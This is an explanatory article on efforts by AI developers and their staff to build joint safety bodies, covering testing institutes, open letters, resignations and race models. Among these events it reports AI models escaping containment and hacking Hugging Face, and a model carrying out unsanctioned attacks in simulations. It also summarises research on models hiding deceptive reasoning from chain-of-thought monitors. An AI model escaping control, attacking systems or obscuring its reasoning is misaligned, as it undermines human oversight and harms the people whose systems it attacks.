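# Joint safety institutions among AI developers and executive resistance to them

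## The companies, their safety teams and the kinds of joint body

A joint safety institution is a lasting arrangement through which competing AI developers share safety information, tests, standards or limits on their work. A few exist, mostly as industry associations and occasional exchanges of tests. More ambitious ones, up to an industry regulator that could punish its members, exist only as plans. Safety staff at AI companies have repeatedly asked for such arrangements because a company cannot hold its rivals to a standard or test their models on its own. Their executives have sometimes agreed, sometimes refused, and sometimes agreed to something smaller.

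In the United States the law leaves most of this to the companies. Tam's legal survey from November 2026, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes a federal policy of voluntary safeguards and several bills, none yet law, that would require audits, incident reports and tests before release. Some states have gone further, with duties that apply to each company separately. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical incidents and to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards those capabilities require. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

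### Frontier developers in late 2026

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, which takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies try. The main American ones are Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta; and the AI arm of SpaceX. Elon Musk founded the SpaceX arm as xAI. It now trades as SpaceXAI, and Musk has said he will rename it SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Microsoft trains its own models and also sells OpenAI's. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the other companies, but it takes part in the politics of AI alongside them.

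Four of these companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. Five have agreed to let the US government test their models, two in 2024 and three more in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Six signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls in September 2026. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive was at the lunch that day but was not among the signatories.

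| Company | Founded the Frontier Model Forum | US testing agreement announced | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | yes | 2026 | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | 2024 | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | 2024 | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | 2026 | no |
| SpaceX (xAI) | no | 2026 | yes |
| Meta | no, joined in 2024 | in neither round | yes |
| Nvidia | no | in neither round | yes |

No Chinese developer appears in any of these columns. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Agreements among the American companies do not cover such models.

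### What safety staff, executives and boards decide

Safety staff find, measure or reduce the dangers of their company's models. Some run evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can, say, break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Security staff protect the model from theft, and policy staff write the safety framework and deal with governments. All of them provide evidence and recommendations, but someone else decides whether to release the model.

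The head of research usually decides which models to train and how much computing power the safety teams get for their tests. The chief executive, alone or with a small group, decides whether and when to release a model. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, an internal group of safety specialists reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership may accept or reject. Anthropic's policy of 2024 gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a designated officer for the policy, and required them to share their reasoning with the board.

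Boards rarely rule on a single model. They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can set up a committee with narrower powers. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised independent board committees with weaker powers, which would receive audit reports and make sure management fixes the faults they identify.

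This division of authority explains why requests for joint bodies go to senior executives. A safety researcher can compare notes with a friend at a rival company, within the limits of a confidentiality agreement, and design a test that both companies might use, but cannot promise a rival access to an unreleased model, commit the company's money or delay a launch. Even a head of research who wants a common standard needs the chief executive to agree to it. Scripps News reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in September 2026 that shared safety standards "need to be priorities now". He added that OpenAI was talking to outside organisations about concrete standards and would have more to share in the coming months.

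### Six forms of joint institution

Joint bodies differ most in what a company has to give up. The order below runs from least to most demanding, but it is rough because a very frank exchange of information may demand more of a company than a very mild standard.

1. Sharing information. Companies hand over data, such as accounts of incidents, newly found ways around a model's safeguards, or methods of testing. The Frontier Model Forum provides a channel for this. Each company still chooses what to disclose and what to do about what it learns.

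2. Common standards. Here a company gives up some control over its own yardsticks, because it can no longer define a dangerous capability or an adequate test as it likes. The White House accord is a light example: its six signatories promised the same set of internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and board committees.

3. Mutual testing. Developers run safety tests on one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. What changes hands is access, and the people who get it work for a competitor. They may find an embarrassing fault, and they may publish it.

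4. A shared testing body. Every member gives the same outside organisation access to its models. If the tests are to affect a release they have to come before it, so the company also gives up some control over timing. No industry-run body of this kind exists for frontier AI; the nearest working example is CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

5. A self-regulatory organisation with sanctions. This is a body, funded or run by an industry, that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. Members hand over control, including the freedom to ignore a finding they dislike. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does this for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine firms or expel them.

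6. Agreed limits on pace. Companies would hold back from training or releasing a more capable model at a time when they were able to build one. That means giving up timing across the whole business, and the revenue that goes with it. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on precautions. AI developers have got as far as calls for a slower pace, including one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026.

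Actual bodies mix these forms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body modelled on FINRA, as OpenAI confirmed in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The proposal they started from included testing before release. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The Partnership on AI, the earliest joint body among these companies, has only shared information and issued guidance. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Its members also include universities and campaign groups. It has published a database of AI incidents and, in 2023, voluntary guidance on releasing large models safely. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 and wrote that it had not found that the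 Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes. This was only one disappointed member's view, but the Partnership had no means of making a company act. Companies gave up almost none of their freedom by joining, which may be why so many large ones did.

### Three kinds of resistance

Executives can reject a joint body outright. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump by phone against an industry standards body in the summer of 2026, according to Scripps News, which attributes the account to Politico. An executive who opposes a joint body may still support rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, but wrote in the same post that "AI needs guardrails". He objected to who would write the rules and whom they would protect.

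Other executives agree on condition that their rivals do the same. The condition can be sincere, because a company that delays a model while its competitors carry on may lose customers without making the world much safer. It can also be a polite refusal, if the executive expects the rivals never to agree. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which it is until a common text has been proposed, and in September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, told CNN that there was "no consensus among them" on standards.

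Executives can also respond by agreeing to a weaker version. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an independent AI regulator similar to FINRA. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, praised its layers of internal evaluation and external audit. He may have objected only to a regulator, or he may have accepted a pledge because it might keep a regulator away. A weaker version can also grow into a stronger one, and an executive who proposes it may believe it is the only version every company would sign.

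### Why a government tester is not a joint industry body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and its new name, adopted in June 2025, left out the word "safety", as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now officially CAISSI, though CAISI is still the more familiar name.

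According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and tests models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers working under these agreements often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying system can do, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

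Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also dates from November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it. UK AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

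Neither institute can stop a release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. A joint industry body could in principle do more, because its members can bind themselves by contract to rules and penalties.

A government tester has other advantages. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not depend on the companies it examines. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government tester can also use the classified knowledge needed to test properly whether a model would help build certain weapons. And developers can show it an unreleased model without revealing that model to a competitor. The UK government noted in a paper that competition law and worries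 about intellectual property limit what firms tell one another, and offered the institute as a trusted go-between.

Public testers, however, depend on politicians. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación in November 2026, found that the American centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could mute awkward findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing that autumn, reporting on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried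 out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices, have a different weakness, which is that developers can limit their access and stop using those whose conclusions they dislike. The proposal behind SAFA, which Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, published in July 2026, tried to combine industry funding with government oversight. By late September, people familiar with the plan were saying the companies would go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

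### Main dates, 2016 to 2026

- September 2016: Six technology companies and laboratories found the Partnership on AI.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute.
- August 2024: The American institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models.
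- July 2026: Demis Hassabis proposes an American standards body for frontier AI on the model of FINRA.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working on such a body with Google and Anthropic, and six companies sign the White House accord.
- December 2026: Federal officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, beginning with an internal team and an external auditor at each company by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

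## Why and when safety staff ask for joint bodies

The case for a joint body usually starts with a disagreement inside one company. Suppose a safety team finds that a new model is good at breaking into computer systems, and wants another month to build monitoring for it. The model earns nothing during that month, and the engineers who build the monitoring cannot work on the next model. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

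If one company delays a launch by a month to add a safeguard, a rival that skips it can win over customers and investors. The rival's model may be just as dangerous, so the public gains little from the delay. A chief executive can therefore turn the safeguard down while agreeing that it would help. If a rule covers both companies, each launches a month later and neither falls behind the other. This gives staff who cannot persuade their own company to adopt the safeguard a reason to ask for a rule that binds rivals too.

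Employees of several companies made this argument in comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the 70 comments that were public on the first day. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to constrain all the laboratories to "minimize their work on catastrophic risks", even though most industry leaders think things could go terribly wrong. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described the same pressure on safety teams. He wrote that they have to sprint every few months to head off new risks and will at some point meet problems that take longer.

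The argument can fail in several ways. Some safeguards are profitable, since customers may prefer a model that does not misbehave, and a company needs no rule to adopt those. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), a blogger who supports the letter, thinks the laboratories invest less in safety than their own interests warrant. If he is right, competition explains only part of the shortfall and bad judgement explains the rest. Executives may also overestimate the threat from rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there is "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. Finally, a rule helps only if it covers the competitors that matter. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American laboratories was feasible, perhaps even straightforward,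 but worried much more about an arms race with China.

### Technical reasons for working together

Safety staff would have some use for a joint body even if the companies did not compete, because developers measure danger differently. OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has its own Critical Capability Levels. A model's score on a hacking test also depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they supply and whether they switch off its safeguards. As a result, two companies can both report that a model falls below a dangerous threshold and mean different things.

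This becomes a serious problem once companies want to make promises to one another, because nobody can tell whether a rival has kept to a limit without a measurement that both sides accept. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the letter that any system for pacing AI has to rest on rigorous evaluations that others can verify, and warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI wrote that if the rules apply only to models on public sale, companies may keep their most advanced systems private and out of reach of independent scrutiny.

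Safety staff also ask for joint bodies so that companies can learn from each other's incidents. Developers train similar systems by similar methods, so a failure at one company suggests that the others could fail in the same way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. A company that hears promptly about a competitor's failure can check its own tests before it has the same accident, but the competitor has commercial and legal reasons to say little.

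Several developers also rely on the same outside contractors. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and commercial firms supply training data to several laboratories. A leak or a careless practice at such a firm can expose all its clients, and each client sees only its own contract. The companies know that a shared supplier is a risk. When Meta bought 49 per cent of the data firm Scale AI in 2025, Google and OpenAI each moved to end their work with it. A common security standard for contractors would have been another way to deal with the risk.

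### From the right to warn to a joint research agenda, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. The signatories wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked each company to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

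The signers wanted that route to lead to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not ask for common standards or tests, and each company could have met their demands alone. The letter is still relevant to joint bodies because staff who are not allowed to discuss a danger outside their company cannot compare it with what colleagues elsewhere have seen.

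*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from July 2025, came closer to a common standard. Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of the testing organisation Apollo Research wrote it with about forty co-authors, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read this chain of thought and sometimes catch the model planning to cheat on a task or deceive its user.

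Korbak and his colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this ability. Some kinds of training may teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless but no longer reflects what drives its behaviour. Newer designs might let a model reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. They recommended that developers design tests of how well monitoring works, publish the results with each new model, and weigh those results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

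A company that gives up readable reasoning may get a cheaper or more capable model, and a competitor that keeps it for safety may fall behind. A common test would at least let outsiders see which companies had given it up. But the authors had no authority over their employers' training methods, and the paper did not create a body to run the test.

### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then announced similar incidents. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Nvidia formed a coalition with Adobe, the security firm CrowdStrike and others to build safety and cybersecurity tools,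 according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

The breaches also led employees of different companies to talk to each other. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees of the main companies for a report that The Irish Times carried in September. Nine of them said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the Hugging Face disclosure to discuss what to do, and many at those gatherings agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. Researchers asking for a shared limit had until then had to argue mostly from forecasts, but they could now point to a named company whose systems a rival developer's models had broken into.

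### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need more time, they wrote, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

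The signers asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They named no industry body and did not define those means, though some indicated in their comments what they had in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with domestic disclosure of what companies are training, what they use internally and how fast they are progressing, and then move to agreements between countries that each side could verify.

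Akrolsmir counted 1,134 signers on the first day: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from smaller companies. By early August, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found 1,324. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Gathering more than 1,100 signatures by the first day almost certainly took some preparation, so the organisers had probably begun before the breach became public. The breach may have done more to increase the number of signers than to prompt the letter.

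Many signers held senior posts. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the head of its safety and alignment work also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies almost immediately. OpenAI put the need at "some point in the future", while Anthropic had already asked the main laboratories in June to consider a coordinated pause.

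The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signers disagreed about a good deal. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing to pace. He hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Yet he thought many frontier capabilities could be used for both good and harm in ways that might already justify pacing.

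Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thought it could do more harm than good. He still signed because he wanted anyone who did attempt it to have planned it in advance rather than improvise in a crisis.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to asking for a joint industry institution. He wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He saw the letter mainly as a way to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it. An executive may privately favour a shared limit but keep quiet for fear that rivals will refuse. A public list of signatories shows that many people at those rivals want the option too, although it cannot commit their employers.

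People with different views on slowing AI development could sign the letter because it was about keeping an option open. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wanted more than the text contained and thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a pause would put AI into a few hands. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that this kind of wording played down the danger. Thezvi defended it as close to the strongest text that so many senior people would sign.

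### The coalition and Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the letter and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, rather than on safety. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts within about a day, according to Fortune.

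*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He thought it too weak because researchers who see the hazards carry on, believing that somebody else will move faster if they stop. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor but feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore evidence of what one insider expected to happen, and he did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing.

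Coxon wanted agreements on the pace of AI development. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates his posts into Turkish, reports that he thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more workable among American laboratories. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

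Some of those who stayed agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, a personal estimate for which he gave no method. He also said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down.

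Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reported that it had begun as a side project and that its founders wanted stronger safeguards and a way for workers to act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and urged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. A group like this could carry a demand from one company to another, which no internal petition can do. But the coalition has no contract with any developer, and its influence depends on how many employees would act together and how much their employers need them.

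### What staff can do, and what has come of it

Most pressure starts with an internal appeal, which outsiders rarely see. After Coxon's posts, some employees urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to six of the people who spoke to The New York Times. That same week, Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories, according to two people who attended. His answer fits the staff's own argument because it made the slowdown depend on rivals. Outsiders cannot tell whether he had decided to say this before the appeals.

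In a joint paper, researchers from different companies can agree on a method without asking their employers to agree on a policy. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for monitoring a model's reasoning, the kind of work that Korbak and his colleagues had called for. But the tests will become a common standard only if OpenAI's competitors adopt them.

The effect of the open letters is harder to trace. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from promises not to criticise it in May 2024, after press reports and shortly before *A Right to Warn* appeared. The California law in force since January 2026 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions are close to part of what the letter's thirteen signers wanted,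 but legislators also had other reasons to act. *Pacing the Frontier* brought quick endorsements from two companies, but endorsing it required little of them because its request was addressed to the government.

Resigning draws attention, but an employee can do it only once. In the week after Coxon left, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The timing suggests that the resignation mattered, but the breaches, the July letter and the pressure from staff had all come first, and nobody can say how much of the response was due to Coxon's posts.

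Employees can also make a protected disclosure, which is a report to a regulator with legal protection against retaliation. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to the authorities. Protected disclosure suits cases of a broken law or a concealed danger, but it does little for someone who wants a joint body, because companies are not legally required to create one. Informal contact with a rival's staff carries no such protection, and OpenAI has reportedly dismissed researchers over alleged leaks.

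### How many of them want this

The July letter is the best evidence of how many employees want coordination, but only a small minority signed it. Andrew Trask compared the first day's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduced his figures.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers counted | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
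| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. The share given for Google is probably too high, because Google employs far more than 10,000 people and some of its signers worked outside DeepMind, for instance in the cloud business. It is also hard to infer from these figures what share of safety staff signed, because recruiters, salespeople and network engineers signed alongside alignment researchers, and there is no public count of each company's safety staff. Thezvi thought that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers had signed, which seems likely from the names at the top of the list.

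Failing to sign is weak evidence of disagreement. Some employees will not have seen the letter in time, and others may have feared for their careers. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, although the request was mild and two of the employers supported it. Differences between companies are stronger evidence. Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, while thezvi found SpaceX's AI arm conspicuously absent. Meta's chief scientist and its director of alignment and risk both signed the same summer that Zuckerberg reportedly argued against an industry standards body. The letter made a different proposal, so their signatures do not prove that they disagreed with him about that body, but evidently not all of Meta's senior researchers opposed coordination.

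The New York Times report draws on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies, which are enough to establish that private chats and dinners about AI risk took place. Six people described the same appeals to executives, so those appeals probably happened. The accounts cannot show what most of the employees' colleagues think, because people who are worried about the pace of AI have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content with it.

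Even sincere signers can differ on what kind of institution they would accept. Schulman wanted the companies to begin by themselves. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, preferred a consortium of scientists, engineers and government leaders accountable to the public. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because she thought the risks "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone". She might well reject a standards body run by the industry.

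## How competition discourages a company from joining

Safety staff and executives often say that a careful company will lose business to a careless one. Whether this risk keeps a company out of a joint safety body depends on how much business it would lose and what it expects its rival to do.

### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two frontier developers must each decide whether to join a shared testing scheme, without knowing what the other will do. Joining costs a company 2 in staff time, computing power and delay. A serious accident would cost each company 20, whichever caused it, because customers and regulators would turn against the whole industry. The chance of an accident is 30 per cent if neither company joins, 25 per cent if one does, and 5 per cent if both do. A company that joins alone also loses an amount *s* in sales to the one that stays out, where *s* is initially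 3.

If both stay out, each expects to lose 0.30 × 20 = 6. If both join, each pays 2 for the tests and expects to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 from accidents, for a total of 3. If only one joins, each expects to lose 0.25 × 20 = 5 from accidents. The joiner also pays 2 for the tests and loses 3 in sales, for a total loss of 10. The outsider gains those 3 in sales, which reduces its loss to 2.

| Result for one company | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
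|---|---|---|
| It joins, *s* = 3 | −3 | −10 |
| It stays out, *s* = 3 | −2 | −6 |
| It joins, *s* = 1 | −3 | −8 |
| It stays out, *s* = 1 | −4 | −6 |

With *s* = 3, a company loses less by staying out whether its rival joins (2 rather than 3) or stays out (6 rather than 10). In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies therefore stay out and lose 6 each, although each would lose only 3 if both joined.

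With *s* = 1, a company does better by joining if its rival joins (−3 against −4), but it still does better by staying out if its rival stays out (−6 against −8). Both companies joining is now a stable outcome, because neither would gain by leaving, but both staying out is also stable. Economists call this an assurance game, since each company would join if it were sure the other would.

If its rival joins, a company gets −3 by joining and −5 + *s* by staying out, where *s* is the value of the sales it would take from the rival by staying out. Joining is therefore better if *s* is below 2. When the second company joins, the chance of an accident falls from 25 to 5 per cent, which is worth 4 to that company, and the tests cost it 2. It gains 2 overall, before subtracting the sales it gives up by joining.

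The first company to join cuts the chance of an accident by only five percentage points. That reduction is worth 1, less than the tests cost, so joining alone isn't worthwhile even if no customer leaves. It would be worthwhile only if the tests attracted enough customers to bring in more than 1 in extra sales. In such a market, Zuckerberg would be right that companies already have enough incentive to be careful.

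Below the threshold, the decision depends on trust. A company that joins gains 2 − *s* if its rival joins too, and loses 1 + *s* if its rival does not. If *p* is the probability that the rival joins, joining is the better choice when *p* is greater than (1 + *s*)/3. With *s* = 1, a company has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will join. With *s* = 3, the required probability is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

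With *s* = 3, a fine of more than 1 for staying out would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and a fine of more than 4 would make joining the better choice whatever the rival did. But an industry body can normally fine only its own members. It would need the government's help, or customers who refused to buy untested models, to penalize a company that never joined.

The example counts only the two companies' interests. The public's losses from an accident could be far greater than 20, so the public might want both companies to join even when they would rather not. With six developers instead of two, each one's decision would make less difference to the overall danger, and a single outsider might win customers from all the others.

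### Racing to the Precipice

The worked example takes the lost sales as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked instead how far competitors would cut safety in a race that only one of them can win. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their model has four ingredients:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
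- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. This is also the probability that its AI works if it wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The team with the highest score, measured as capability minus safety, wins. A team that cuts safety is therefore more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

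Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. The benefit of winning instead of letting another team win is the safety level times *e*, the enmity between teams. But the team already wins one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and lowering safety makes each of those wins slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the team chooses full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

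If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. The weakest teams take the greatest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. For example, the lead might be 0.2 and the enmity 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by lowering its own to just under 0.3, and would accept that risk because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

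Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. They are usually least safe when they know every team's capability, but when µ and enmity are both low, this can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

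This is a problem for supporters of mutual testing, because developers that test one another's unreleased models will learn how close the race is, and a leader that finds a rival just behind it may hurry. But Armstrong and colleagues also thought that sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims could reduce hostility, and that friendlier teams might agree to stop cutting safety. A joint body could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. It could limit the harm by sharing test methods and accounts of failures while keeping capability scores confidential. Confidentiality matters less for released models, which rivals can already test.

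The model leaves out most of what happens in a market. It has one finish line and one possible disaster, with no customers, courts or regulators to punish carelessness along the way. Teams cannot retaliate against a rival in a later round. They also get no warning from smaller accidents, whereas the real developers could learn from the breaches of July 2026.

### Five conditions for cooperation

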